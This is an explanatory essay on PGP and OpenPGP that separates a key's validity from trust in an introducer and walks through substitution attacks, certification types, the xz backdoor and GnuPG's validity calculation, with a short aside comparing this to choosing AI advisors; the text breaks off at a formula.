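# Key validity and trust in an introducer in PGP, and what the distinction offers for choosing AI advisors

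## Why PGP needed introducers

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is a program for encrypting and signing email and files. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released it in 1991, and its message format, now called OpenPGP, is still in use. PGP users have to decide whether a key belongs to the person named on it, which is the key's validity, and how far to rely on that person's word about other people's keys, which is owner trust. PGP keeps the two decisions separate. It needs owner trust because users often learn that a key is valid from an introducer, someone whose statements about other people's keys they have decided to accept. PGP needs introducers because public-key cryptography has a weakness that stronger encryption does not fix.

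### Keys, signatures and names

Older ciphers use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. The sender and receiver must first agree on that key over a channel nobody can tap, but as Zimmermann (1994) pointed out in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, people who already have such a channel hardly need cryptography. A large group also needs many keys. If n people all want to write to one another in private, each pair needs its own key, for a total of n(n−1)/2, according to the Free Software Foundation's *The GNU Privacy Handbook* (1999), the manual for GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. A hundred people would need 4,950 keys.

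Public-key cryptography avoids both difficulties. Each user makes one pair of keys, so a hundred people need only a hundred pairs. The public key can go to anyone, while the private key stays secret, and knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. Only the matching private key can decrypt what a sender encrypts with the public key. The Free Software Foundation's handbook compares the public key to an open safe. Anyone can put a document inside and lock it, but only the person with the combination can get the document out.

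Public-key encryption is slow, so in practice PGP uses it to encrypt only a session key, not the whole message. *RFC 9580*, the current OpenPGP standard by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, describes how this works. The sender's program generates a random session key for that one message, encrypts the session key with the receiver's public key, and uses the session key to encrypt the message with a fast conventional cipher. The receiver's program recovers the session key with the private key and then decrypts the message. Who can read the message therefore depends on whose public key the sender used to encrypt the session key.

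A key pair also produces digital signatures. The signer's program computes a hash of the document, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses the private key to make a signature from it. The reader's program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the signer's public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this document. The check doesn't identify that holder, because a key is only a large number.

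A user ID is a line of text attached to a public key, usually a name and an email address. The person who creates the key can type anything there. For example, the GnuPG prompt reproduced in the handbook offers a model user ID in the name of Heinrich Heine, a poet who died in 1856. The link between a public key and a user ID, called a binding, is on its own only a claim.

A public key is too long to read aloud, so programs compute a fingerprint from it, a much shorter string that two people can compare. The sample fingerprint in the handbook has forty characters in ten groups of four. The key ID is even shorter but less dependable. Wouters and colleagues warn programmers not to assume that key IDs are unique.

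Users keep the public keys they collect in a file called a keyring, and they often find new ones on key servers, which are searchable public directories. Some servers confirm that the person uploading a key controls the email address on it, but the large network of servers that copy keys to one another does not, according to pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024*. Anyone could therefore have uploaded a key that appears on that network under someone's name.

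### The substitution attack

Suppose that Alice writes to Blake, and that Chloe wants to read what she writes. Chloe does not need to break the cipher. She can proceed as follows:

1. She creates a new key pair and types in Blake's name and email address as the user ID.
2. She gets the new public key onto Alice's keyring in place of Blake's, either by tampering with the keyring or by posting the false key where Alice will download it.
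3. Alice encrypts a message with the key that carries Blake's name.
4. Chloe intercepts the message, decrypts it with her own private key and reads it.
5. She encrypts it again, this time with Blake's real public key, and sends it on.

Blake receives a message that opens normally, and Alice gets a sensible reply, so neither has any reason to be suspicious. The Free Software Foundation's handbook, which gives this example, calls it by its usual name, a man-in-the-middle attack.

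Zimmermann described a similar attack involving a bulletin board system, a dial-up forerunner of the web forum, and added that the attacker can forge signatures as well as read mail. Once Alice has the false key on her keyring, Chloe can send her a signed message as Blake. Alice's program will report a good signature because it checks the signature against the key that Chloe made.

Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because the encryption is working correctly. A longer key would make the message harder to read without the private key, but Chloe has the private key. Signing the letters does not help either. OpenPGP programs sign a message before encrypting it, so when Chloe decrypts Alice's letter, she finds the signature intact. She passes it along with the text, and Blake's check succeeds.

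PGP-type programs have each key sign its own user ID, which the handbook calls self-signing. This prevents Chloe from changing the email address on Blake's genuine key undetected, since she cannot produce his signature on the altered version. However, she can still make a different key, put Blake's name on it and sign that name herself.

*Web of Trust*, a chapter in the documentation of Sequoia-PGP, another OpenPGP program, explains the underlying difficulty. A computer can work out whether a key made a signature from the file, the signature and the key alone, but it can't calculate which key belongs to an email address. Any address can go with any key, so a person has to do the work of finding out whether a particular binding is correct. Zimmermann called the protection of public keys from tampering the "Achilles' heel of public key cryptography".

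People tend to avoid checking bindings, so it makes sense to do the work once and keep the result. In OpenPGP, the person who has checked a binding signs it. This signature is a certification, and making one is often called "signing a key". Other people can then use the certification without repeating the check, provided they have some reason to rely on whoever made it.

### Three ways to learn that a key is right

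The simplest course is for Alice to get the key from Blake in person. She can also download a copy from anywhere and compare its fingerprint with him over the telephone, if she is sure she is talking to Blake. If the fingerprints match, she has the right key, and she can certify it with her own so that her program will detect any later tampering. This is direct trust, which depends only on the two of them, but it is slow. Blake may live a thousand miles away, or Alice may never have heard his voice. A hundred people who each check everyone else's key in person would also have to make 4,950 comparisons, the kind of pairwise work that public keys were supposed to reduce.

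Hierarchical trust replaces all these meetings with a central certifying authority that checks and signs keys. Everyone needs a genuine copy of only the authority's own key, and accepts whatever that key has signed. Secure websites work this way, under a standard called X.509, and the companies that make web browsers decide which authorities count. This leaves users with almost nothing to do or decide. As pgpkeys.eu describes it, the receiver can either trust the sender's chosen authority completely or throw the message away. A careless or dishonest authority can mislead everyone who depends on it. Zimmermann still thought the arrangement especially suitable for large, centrally run companies and government bodies.

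PGP characteristically relies on acquaintances to vouch for keys. Suppose David knows both Alice and Blake, has checked Blake's key, and certifies it. If Alice already has a good copy of David's key, she can verify his certification, and Chloe cannot forge one because she lacks David's private key. If Alice is only moderately confident in David's care, she can look for a second or third person who has certified the same key. Accepting a key on the basis of several certifications, when one alone would not be enough, is known as cumulative trust. Zimmermann advised users to collect certifications on their own keys from a variety of people, in the hope that any new correspondent would trust at least one of them. He expected this to produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence", now commonly called the web of trust, in which no single person's mistake would make the whole system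 fail.

The drawback is that each user has to decide whom to rely on. According to Sequoia-PGP's chapter, a certification doesn't show how carefully its maker checked the binding, so Alice has to form her own opinion of David. This extra effort is one of the main reasons OpenPGP has struggled to spread, according to pgpkeys.eu.

David acts as an introducer, a term that fits the design better than "authority". In Zimmermann's guide, a certifying authority is a special case of an introducer, a widely trusted person or body that regularly introduces users to each other. Zimmermann disliked the compulsion in government-backed schemes of the time, such as Privacy Enhanced Mail, which relied on authorities who, in his words, "dictate who you must trust". David can state that a key is Blake's, but Alice decides how much his statement is worth, and someone else may decide differently. Alice can still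 choose an official authority as one of her introducers, or as the only one. Under the guide, introducers should certify a key only if they know firsthand who owns it, a higher standard than they need for using the key to send a letter.

### From PGP to OpenPGP

PGP 1.0 went onto the internet on 6 June 1991. The trust model came with PGP 2.0 in September 1992, after volunteer engineers had joined the project, as Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). The user's guide quoted above is for version 2.6.2, from October 1994.

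The format was first published as a specification, RFC 1991, in August 1996, according to Bortzmeyer (2024), in *RFC 9580 : OpenPGP*. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. A year later, Zimmermann and his colleague Jon Callas asked the IETF to set up a working group for a standard to be called OpenPGP. According to Koch (2007), in *GnuPG's 10th birthday*, they mainly wanted to keep strong encryption available even if the company then selling PGP gave it up. Another firm soon bought that company and stopped developing PGP in 2002, although a new company later revived it.

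Werner Koch, who wrote that history, is the German programmer who created GnuPG. He built it to avoid the patented algorithms that PGP used. He released a barely working first version on 20 December 1997, and version 1.0.0 followed on 7 September 1999.

The working group has since revised its standard several times. The current version is RFC 9580, which replaced RFC 4880 on 31 July 2024 (IETF, 2024). In June 2026, *Post-Quantum Cryptography in OpenPGP* (Kousidis, Roth and colleagues, 2026) extended it with algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Since late 2023, GnuPG has instead followed LibrePGP, a rival specification that Koch started after disagreeing with the working group over changes to the format, as Ivezic reports in *Post-Quantum OpenPGP Arrives* (2026).

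The standard by Wouters and colleagues defines how programs write and read keys, signatures and messages, but leaves the storage and management of keys outside its scope. Two programs can therefore read the same certifications on the same key and differ in whether they treat the key as valid.

### A parallel question about AI advisors

Alice's reliance on David has a counterpart in choosing AI advisors. Many people now take guidance from AI systems on subjects they know too little about to check the answers fully. Here, "advisor" means an AI system or a person who gives such guidance. An advisor may eventually be unable to help, or the company that runs it may withdraw it, and the user will then need another. The user can ask the current advisor which system to rely on next, but the answer is a judgment about another advisor, and a user who could not fully check the original advice may be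 no better able to check this judgment. The user may also have reason to wonder which system is answering under a familiar name. If someone knows which AI system they are dealing with, and it has advised them well on their taxes or their health, how much reason does that give them to accept its choice of the next advisor?

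## What it means for a key to be valid

A key is valid for Alice when her program accepts that the key belongs to the person or address in its user ID. *The PGP Trust Model*, a paper on PGP's design, describes validity as confidence in the binding between the user ID and the key. A program may accept a binding fully, partly or not at all.

Validity applies to the binding between a key and a user ID, so one key can have several validities. Suppose Blake puts a work address and a private address on the same key, and David certifies only the work address. Alice's program may then accept the work address but have no grounds for accepting the private one. GnuPG therefore prints a validity beside each user ID. In a sample session from the Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers*, the screen for one key shows "trust: unknown" and "validity: full", with "full" again next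 to the user ID. The user has established whose key it is but has not yet rated its owner as an introducer.

Validity also depends on the keyring. Wouters and colleagues let the receiver of a signature make the final decision about validity, so the same key can be valid for Alice, who relies on David, and not for Erin, who has never heard of him. A large number of certifications does not change this. Ulrich and Holz (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, considered an attacker who invents many people and uses their keys to certify a false key for Bob. They thought the attack unlikely to work, because Alice's program would count those certifications only if she had set a trust value by hand for the attacker and the invented people.

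A program can accept a false binding or fail to accept a correct one. Blake's real key is not valid for Erin, although the binding is correct. Chloe's false key would become valid for Alice if Alice relied fully on David and he certified it without checking. Alice's program uses only the certifications and ratings it has, and these can lead to the wrong answer.

### Good signatures, current keys and honest owners

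The word "valid" has other uses in cryptography, and they are easy to mix up with this one. Gallagher and Gillmor (2026), in *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar*, a draft of changes to the OpenPGP standard, complain that the standard itself uses the term ambiguously. They divide the checking of a signature into five stages:

1. The program can read the signature, because it is well formed.
2. The signature is in the right place, for example attached to the user ID it covers.
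3. The mathematics works out.
4. The signature has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.
5. A valid key made the signature.

Chloe's forged letter from Blake passes the first four stages because she signed it properly this morning with a working key. Alice's program can reject it only at the fifth stage, because nobody Alice relies on has certified that the key is Blake's. If the program accepts Blake's key at this stage because of David's certification, it must put that certification through the same five stages, including checking whether David's key is valid.

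"Validity" can also refer to dates. Gallagher and Gillmor use the word for the period from a key's creation to its expiry or revocation, as when we call a passport valid. "Current" is a clearer word for a key within that period. Alice should not use a key that has expired or that its owner has revoked, no matter who certified it, but a current key may still carry a false name. The key and its link to a name can expire separately. In version 4 of the key format, an owner can set one expiry date for the key and an earlier one for the self-signature on the main user ID. After the earlier date, the key still works but is no longer linked to that name or address. An employee on a one-year contract might want this for a work address.

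Finally, a valid key may belong to a dishonest person. If Chloe makes a key in her own name and David certifies it after checking her passport, his certification is correct. Alice can be confident that a message signed with that key comes from Chloe, but that gives her no reason to believe what Chloe writes.

### Four grades of checking

A certifier might compare fingerprints face to face or only glance at an email before certifying a key. OpenPGP has four types of certification, numbered 0x10 to 0x13 in hexadecimal, that let the certifier record how carefully they checked.

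| Type | Name | Certifier's claim about checking, in the standard by Wouters and colleagues | Rule proposed by Gallagher and Gillmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x10 | Generic | No particular claim | Use for certifying other people's keys |
| 0x11 | Persona | No check at all | Give it no weight as evidence of a binding |
| 0x12 | Casual | Some casual checking | Stop making these |
| 0x13 | Positive | Substantial checking | Use only for signing one's own user ID |

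Wouters and colleagues call the vagueness of these meanings "a feature of the system". They reason that since each receiver decides what to accept, one person's casual check may be more rigorous than some authority's positive one. That is a fair reason to leave the decision to Alice, but it also means that the grade does little to help her decide. She would first have to know what David means by "casual", and if she knows him that well, she hardly needs the label. Most programs make every certification generic. Some can issue the other three types, but few treat them differently, according to Wouters and colleagues.

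In *OpenPGP Signatures and Signed Messages* (2025), and again in their June 2026 draft, Gallagher and Gillmor propose giving up the grades, which they call "ill-defined". Nobody defined "some casual verification", so programmers and users never agreed on what a casual certification meant. Under the proposed rules, a program that receives a certification of someone else's key must treat it the same way whether it is generic, casual or positive. Persona certifications remain an exception, since many programs already ignored them when calculating trust. The rules forbid people to make persona certifications on their own keys, which would state that they had not checked their own identity. These working drafts will change the standard only if the IETF approves them.

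The grades failed because they had certifiers rate their own care on a public scale without any account of what earned each mark. "I compared the fingerprint with him in person" would have been more useful to a stranger than "positive". OpenPGP lets a certifier attach such a statement to a signature as a notation, a short labelled piece of text. Gallagher and Gillmor would allow a persona certification to carry a notation about a user ID without implying that the certifier vouches for the binding. Alice would still have to decide whether to believe the notation.

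### Hard cases of "belongs to"

So far a key has belonged to Blake in an obvious sense, but some cases strain the phrase.

*The PGP Trust Model* points out that a user ID need not be anyone's legal name. Suppose a novelist has written to readers for ten years as "Nightjar" and publishes a key under that name. David can check that the key belongs to the person who has been writing as Nightjar, perhaps by asking for the fingerprint through an address the novelist has long used. If the key is that person's, the binding is correct. Readers learn that their letters will reach the same writer as before, but not who that writer is. Certifiers who insist on a passport would refuse to sign this key, as OpenPGP's rules allow.

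If two men named John Smith each have a key with that name in the user ID, both bindings are correct and both keys may be valid for Alice. Her program can't determine which man she means. An email address in the user ID usually distinguishes them, if she knows the right address. One person may also have several keys. Ulrich and Holz found this common in the database of published keys, and give the example of someone who keeps business and private matters separate. A second key in Blake's name is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

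Most user IDs contain a name and an email address, and each needs a different check. A key server that confirms the uploader controls the address has not checked the name. A certification covers the whole user ID, so a server that issued one after this test would seem to vouch for the name as well. In their 2025 draft, Gallagher and Gillmor suggest that a server could instead countersign the owner's self-signature. They suggest this to keep large numbers of automatic certifications from accumulating on keys.

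Theft is the hardest case. Suppose David checks Blake's key properly and certifies it, and a month later Chloe copies the private half from Blake's laptop. David's statement was true, and the key is still the one Blake made, but Chloe can now read mail encrypted to it and sign as Blake. Alice's program will keep treating the key as valid until she receives a revocation, and Gallagher and Gillmor note that the distribution of revocations has been unreliable. Even after a prompt revocation, Alice cannot use the dates to sort Blake's old letters from Chloe's new ones, because anyone with a compromised key can easily backdate a signature, as Gallagher (2026) observes in *OpenPGP Signatures*. The standard treats every signature from such a key as suspect.

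"Belongs to" must therefore mean that only the person named controls the private key. A certifier can gather evidence of this when checking the key, but cannot promise that it will remain true.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems, carried a genuine signature from a maintainer who had sabotaged it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported a backdoor in it on 29 March, after noticing that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. On several Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

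In his statement *xz backdoor* (2024), the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, wrote that the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor and that his co-maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed them. According to Freund, part of the backdoor was only in these archives, not in the project's public source code. Anyone who checked the signature could therefore confirm that they had the exact file Jia Tan intended to distribute.

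The signature alone could not rule out that the key had been stolen. Persson, writing on a mailing list for the Linux distribution Fedora, noted that the same key had apparently signed older releases. He reasoned that either the attacker had been preparing for a long time or someone had broken into an honest developer's accounts and taken the key. The project's history, which Russ Cox reconstructed from public emails and code changes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), points to the first explanation.

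Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021, and more followed. From April 2022, people writing as "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. On 29 June 2022 he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. Many of the complainers' email addresses have never been found anywhere else, and Cox thinks it likely that the attacker invented these people to put pressure on Collin. Russ Allbery, a Debian developer, remarked in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) that Collin had followed the usual advice to overworked maintainers to find someone to share the work.

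Most of that work was good. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one, in notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz. He marked most of them "OK", and the earliest one he identified as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024. On 20 March 2024, nine days before Freund's public warning, Collin was still proposing, in a patch titled *MAINTAINERS*, to list Jia Tan as "the other maintainer" of related code in the Linux kernel.

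The key itself was valid. The details that Ormandy (2024) published in *finding similar compromises* show a creation date of 28 December 2022 and a self-signature of type 0x13. On a literal reading of the standard, a signature of this type declares that the signer has substantially verified the key owner's identity, and here Jia Tan was both signer and owner. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) presume that the name is a pseudonym, but the binding was still correct in the sense that applied to Nightjar, because the key belonged to the contributor whom everyone on the project knew as Jia Tan.

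Some developers hoped more certification would have helped. Soon after the disclosure, Lovergine (2024), in *xz backdoor*, a message to a Debian mailing list, asked how anyone could trust software from two maintainers whose keys nobody had signed. But James (2024), a Gentoo developer who had been part of the xz community for years, wrote in *Last rites* that Jia Tan's key had been signed with Collin's. Lovergine may have seen a copy without that certification. James also argued that no check of the chain of trust would have helped, because Jia Tan really was a release manager and Collin had consented to it, though under pressure.

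James is right about the check that PGP performs. Lovergine's complaint is stronger if certifiers insist on meeting people and seeing their documents. An attacker known only through email would have had to send someone to meet them, and a developer with a known legal name has more to lose from being caught. This might have deterred the attack, but it could not have revealed what the developer intended to do.

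PGP also has no setting for whether someone will write and release software honestly, which is what Collin and the Linux distributions misjudged about Jia Tan. Owner trust covers only how well someone checks other people's keys. If a packager had given Jia Tan the lowest rating, PGP would have ignored Jia Tan's certifications of other people's keys but still reported the signature on xz 5.6.0 as good.

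## What it means to trust an introducer

Owner trust is a user's private rating of how well a key's owner checks other people's keys before certifying them, regardless of what else the user thinks of that owner. When Alice receives a key that David has certified, her program uses her rating of David to work out how much his certification counts. GnuPG's prompt, which the Free Software Foundation reproduces in its handbook, has the user rate how far they trust the person "to correctly verify other users' keys", for instance by looking at passports or comparing fingerprints from different sources.

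### The four levels

The handbook defines four levels of owner trust. *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* (1993), an older description of PGP's file formats, lists four similar levels. PGP set them by asking the user whether they would always trust the key's owner to certify other public keys.

| Level | Meaning in the handbook | Nearest answer in PGP 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The user knows nothing about the owner's judgment in signing keys | I don't know |
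| None | The user knows that the owner signs keys improperly | No |
| Marginal | The owner understands what signing a key implies and checks keys properly first | Usually |
| Full | The owner understands key signing very well, and their signature is as good as the user's own | Yes |

Other people's keys all start at "unknown". The program ignores the owner's certifications at this level, just as it does at "none". But according to *What is Ownertrust?*, a GPGTools help page for Mac users, choosing "never" (its name for "none") records that the owner is known to check keys badly. Alice can then later tell the people she has ruled out from those she hasn't rated.

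A marginal introducer in the handbook's sense checks keys properly and falls short of full trust only in depth of understanding, although the word "marginal" suggests someone barely acceptable. Other sources describe the level differently. The PGP 2.2 answer, "usually", suggests someone who sometimes slips. Engelfriet (1998), in *The comp.security.pgp FAQ*, gives the answer as "sometimes", which is weaker still. In *The PGP Trust Model*, a marginal introducer may be fully competent, but the user isn't sure. Alice could therefore give the same rating to someone known to skip one check in ten and to someone she has met only once, who may have no fault at all.

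The handbook does define PGP's levels of trust, so Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni are a little harsh when they complain in *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG* that PGP never explicitly defines what its levels mean. But the handbook's own advice strays from its definitions. It suggests that a user might fully trust a few careful friends and marginally trust everyone else on the keyring. By the handbook's definition, marginal trust would be right for the others only if they all checked keys properly.

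Jonczy and his colleagues also object that one marginal introducer may be twice as trustworthy as another. They built a version of GnuPG in which the user enters the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone is a reliable introducer. This allows finer distinctions, but they don't say whether the number is a frequency or a degree of belief. Alice will also rarely have a count of David's mistakes from which to calculate it. GPGTools instead advises its users to avoid the marginal level because it is too complex.

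### Why users set the rating themselves

PGP calculates validity, but it cannot calculate owner trust, because a certification does not show how carefully the signer checked the binding. *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* states that the owner trust rating is "not computed from anything" and that the program has to ask the user for an opinion. If Alice's program let other people's opinions set the rating, Chloe could invent many people to recommend her. OpenPGP later added trust signatures, which let one person vouch for another as an introducer, but Alice must still choose whose recommendations to accept.

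Maintaining these ratings is work for the user. According to GnuPG's wiki, most people do not want to do it, and without ratings the program accepts only the keys they have signed themselves.

The rating is also private, whereas David usually makes his certifications for others to see. *The PGP Trust Model* gives two reasons. Secrecy protects users' opinions of each other, and those opinions differ, so Alice's rating of David may be no use to Erin. Alice would also find it harder to be frank if David could look up his rating. And if Chloe could read the ratings, she would know whose private key was most worth stealing. The paper treats validity as secret too, because it can reveal the ratings. If Alice announced that her program accepted Erin's key, and only David had certified it, anyone could work out that she relied on David.

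GnuPG therefore stores the ratings in a separate database and leaves them out when a user exports a key. PGP 2.2 kept them in the keyring file, in a record after each key, but never exported that record with the key. It also gave every newly added key a blank record, so Chloe could not send Alice a key already marked as fully trusted.

### Carol and Fran

Zimmermann and Jon Callas use two acquaintances to show how narrow owner trust is. Alice would trust Carol with her life but not to sign keys, so she should give Carol the lowest rating. She should give Fran the highest, even though she dislikes her, because Fran is scrupulous about signing keys.

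A close friend can easily be a poor introducer. Carol might certify any key that arrives with a friend's name on it because asking for proof seems rude. Fran, whom Alice avoids at parties, might be a better introducer because she insists on seeing a passport even from someone she has known for years. Alice has good reasons to like Carol, but they have nothing to do with keys. Similarly, a programmer who admired Jia Tan's work on xz would have learned nothing from it about how carefully Jia Tan checked other people's keys.

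Alice can certify a key she knows is Carol's and still give Carol the lowest rating as an introducer, because certifying a key does not express approval of its owner.

*Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* describes a feature, marked as not implemented, that would have made the rating narrower still by letting the user overrule an introducer's usual rating for a single certification. In its example, Oliver North, a White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra scandal, has certified a key for Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The program would have reminded the user that they usually trusted North to sign keys, then asked whether they trusted him to certify this one. This would help when an introducer is generally reliable but has a motive to deceive people about one particular person. Without it, Alice's rating of David applies equally to his certifications of friends,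 rivals and strangers.

### Valid keys and trusted owners

Validity and owner trust are separate, so a key can have either without the other. The table shows what Alice's program does with certifications made by the keys of Carol, Fran and two new people.

| | Alice trusts the owner as an introducer | Alice does not trust the owner as an introducer |
|---|---|---|
| Key valid | Fran, who compared fingerprints with Alice in person. The program counts her certifications. | Carol, who did the same. Alice can write to her in private, but the program ignores her certifications. |
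| Key not valid | Grace, a notary whom Alice knows to be meticulous. Alice found a key in Grace's name on a key server, and nobody she relies on has certified it. The program ignores its certifications. | Henry, a stranger whose key came attached to an email. The program ignores its certifications. |

Alice thinks highly of Grace, but the program does not count certifications from Grace's supposed key because Alice does not yet know whether the key is Grace's. Chloe could have made it and typed Grace's name into the user ID. If the program counted the key's certifications, Chloe could then take advantage of Grace's reputation.

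PGP 2.2 ruled this combination out by asking for a rating only when a key became fully valid. GnuPG lets users enter a rating earlier, but the rating has no effect until the key is valid. In an example from the Free Software Foundation, a trusted woman's certification does not count because her own key is only marginally valid. It starts to count when another introducer's certification makes her key fully valid, although her trust rating has not changed. GPGTools advises users to give full trust only after they have verified and signed the owner's key.

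Validity does not create owner trust. In the handbook's sample session, GnuPG displays "q/f" beside Blake's key, for unknown owner trust and full validity. When Alice rates his owner trust as marginal, this changes to "m/f". More proof that the key is Blake's would not have changed the first letter. GnuPG labels both letters "trust", and the Free Software Foundation concedes in a footnote that using the word in two senses can be confusing.

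GPGTools stresses that a change in Blake's rating affects only the keys he has certified, not the validity of his own key. PGP gives the user's own key the highest validity and the highest trust, because every calculation has to start from a key that needs no introducer.

### Four ways an introducer can fail

David's key could certify a false binding because he does not know how to check a key, does not bother to check, or lies, or because someone else has his private key. Owner trust combines his competence, care, honesty and key security into one rating.

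Competence includes knowing which checks an attacker can defeat. With the PGP keys of the time, an attacker could forge a key with an identical fingerprint, so Engelfriet advises anyone comparing fingerprints by telephone to ask for the key's size and key ID as well. An introducer who did not know this could compare every character of the fingerprint and still certify Chloe's key.

Someone who knows all this may still not bother to check a key carefully. The Free Software Foundation calls it selfish to sign a key with just enough confidence for one's own needs, because other people with stricter needs may depend on the signature. Suppose David writes to Blake only about chess. David may need no more than a quick look at an email before signing Blake's key, but Alice may be about to rely on that signature to send Blake documents that could get her fired. Engelfriet's test for certifiers is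 whether they would swear to the person's identity in court.

Honesty is separate from skill and care, because a skilled and careful person may still lie. According to *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2*, the rating should reflect the owner's personal integrity as well as their competence and judgment in signing keys. GnuPG's question covers only correct checking. A user who answers it literally could give full trust to someone who always identifies a key's owner correctly but sometimes certifies the wrong name on purpose.

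Key security is the easiest of the four to forget, and GnuPG's question doesn't cover it. Anyone who obtains David's private key can make certifications in his name, and Alice's program will give them the weight she assigned to his. Engelfriet warns that if David takes his private key to a friend's computer to sign the friend's key there, a doctored copy of PGP could steal both his key and his passphrase. Ellison and Schneier (2000) observe in *Ten Risks of PKI* that when cryptographers call a certifying authority "trusted", they mean only that it looks after its own private keys well.

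Alice has different evidence about each of these. She can ask David how he checks a key, and she might see him do it at a key-signing party, where PGP users meet to identify one another. She may have known him long enough to judge his honesty. She probably has no idea how he protects his laptop. Any one failure can produce a false certification, so strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. If David were 90 percent dependable in each respect, and the failures were unrelated, he would avoid all four failures only about 66 percent of the time.

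### Careless and dishonest introducers

Critics can object that a single scale gives the same rating to a careless introducer and a dishonest one, although they are dangerous in different ways. A careless introducer makes mistakes more or less at random, and most of them do no harm because most keys are genuine, whereas a dishonest one can certify fifty keys correctly and then lie about the one that matters. David's good record is therefore decent evidence of his competence and care, but much weaker evidence of his honesty.

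The difference matters more when Alice relies on several people at once. Suppose each of three introducers would wrongly certify a particular false key one time in ten. All three will certify it one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are working together. The finer scale proposed by Jonczy and colleagues does not remove this problem, because their calculation treats the introducers' failures as independent.

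Some designers distinguish the two kinds of failure. In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman disputes a proof by Raph Levien about Advogato, a website where free software developers certified one another. Levien had distinguished "bad" accounts from "confused" ones, which are genuine but may certify bad ones. A commenter on Ruderman's post argued that the proof holds if attackers can persuade confused members to certify only bad accounts, but fails if attackers can persuade those members to certify anyone. A designer who uses a single reliability score for both bad and confused members cannot state that condition.

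The best defence of PGP is that the program uses the rating only to decide how much a certification counts. If Alice knows that David signs keys improperly, she rates him "none", and his certifications count for nothing whether he is lazy or dishonest. The handbook reserves the marginal and full levels for people who check properly, so a known liar should never receive either. Alice can remember her reasons in far more detail than any menu would allow.

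This works well for people Alice already knows are dishonest. It works less well for people she only suspects, because PGP treats someone rated "marginal" as an honest but less expert checker, and two or three possible liars may be friends acting together. She can instead rate anyone whose honesty she doubts as "none", however skilled they are, and save "marginal" for people whose only likely fault is inexperience or haste. The program cannot check whether she has followed this rule.

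## How marginal and full trust are turned into validity

Once Alice has rated David and her other introducers, her program can decide which keys to accept without further input from her. It counts the certifications on each key, ignoring those from people she has not rated or has rated "none". If the count reaches a threshold, the key is valid.

According to Jonczy and colleagues, PGP by default accepts a key that has one certification from a fully trusted introducer or two from marginally trusted ones, while GnuPG requires one full certification or three marginal ones. GnuPG also rejects any key more than five certifications away from the user's own, according to the handbook section *Validating other keys on your public keyring*. Users can change all of these numbers. Requiring more certifications means that more people would have to conspire to deceive Alice, but also that fewer genuine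 keys will be accepted.

### The procedure in GnuPG

A comment in GnuPG's source code outlines the calculation, which works outward from the user's key in rounds:

1. The program starts a list of introducers. At first the list contains only the user's own key, which the program accepts without evidence.
2. It goes through the other keys on the keyring, skipping any that have expired or that their owners have revoked.
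3. For each user ID on a key, it looks for certifications made by keys on the list. It keeps one count for fully trusted introducers and another for marginally trusted ones.
4. If either count reaches its threshold, the user ID becomes fully valid. If at least one certification counted but neither threshold was reached, the user ID becomes marginally valid.
5. It makes a new list from the keys that have just become fully valid and goes back to step 2. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if a round produces no new introducers.

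In the first round, Alice is the only introducer, so the program finds the keys she has signed. In the second round, it uses those keys to find keys one step further away. Five rounds therefore reach keys up to five steps from hers.

The program keeps its counts from one round to the next, so a key can become fully valid by gaining one marginal certification in the second round and two more in the third. Each introducer's key goes on the list only once, so the program doesn't count the same certification twice. A key can go on the list as soon as one of its user IDs is fully valid. If David certifies only Blake's work address, for example, Blake's key can still introduce others, although his private address remains unconfirmed.

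Alice's own signature is always enough to make a key fully valid. When the code finds her signature, it sets the full count to its threshold, even if she has asked for two or three fully trusted introducers. Every other result starts from her key, so a mistake there affects many other results. In June 2026, a user reported that GnuPG still gave a key full validity because of the user's own signature, after the user had revoked the key that made the signature. The GnuPG developer Philip (2026) quotes the steps that reproduce the fault.

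Marginal validity gives Alice some information, but the program doesn't use it to calculate the validity of other keys. If Blake's key is only marginally valid, the program ignores every certification made with it, however much Alice trusts Blake as an introducer.

A test that Goutte-Gattat (2017) wrote for GnuPG shows how these rules work. Alice has signed one key, the owner of that key has signed three others, and the owners of those three have signed a final key. GnuPG accepts the first key immediately. It doesn't accept the others because Alice has not rated anyone. When she gives the first owner full trust, the three keys become fully valid. The final key stays at "unknown" until she rates the people who signed it. It becomes marginally valid when she gives two of them marginal trust, and fully valid when she gives the third marginal trust too.

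Goutte-Gattat then tightens the settings. With a limit of two steps, the final key is too many steps away to be validated. When the program also requires signatures from two fully trusted introducers, the three middle keys drop to marginal validity because each has only one such signature. The first key keeps its full validity because Alice signed it.

### Whether full and marginal certifications add up

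Jonczy and colleagues also give a formula, taken from a textbook by William Stallings, that combines both kinds of certification into a single score called key legitimacy:

L = c/C + m/M

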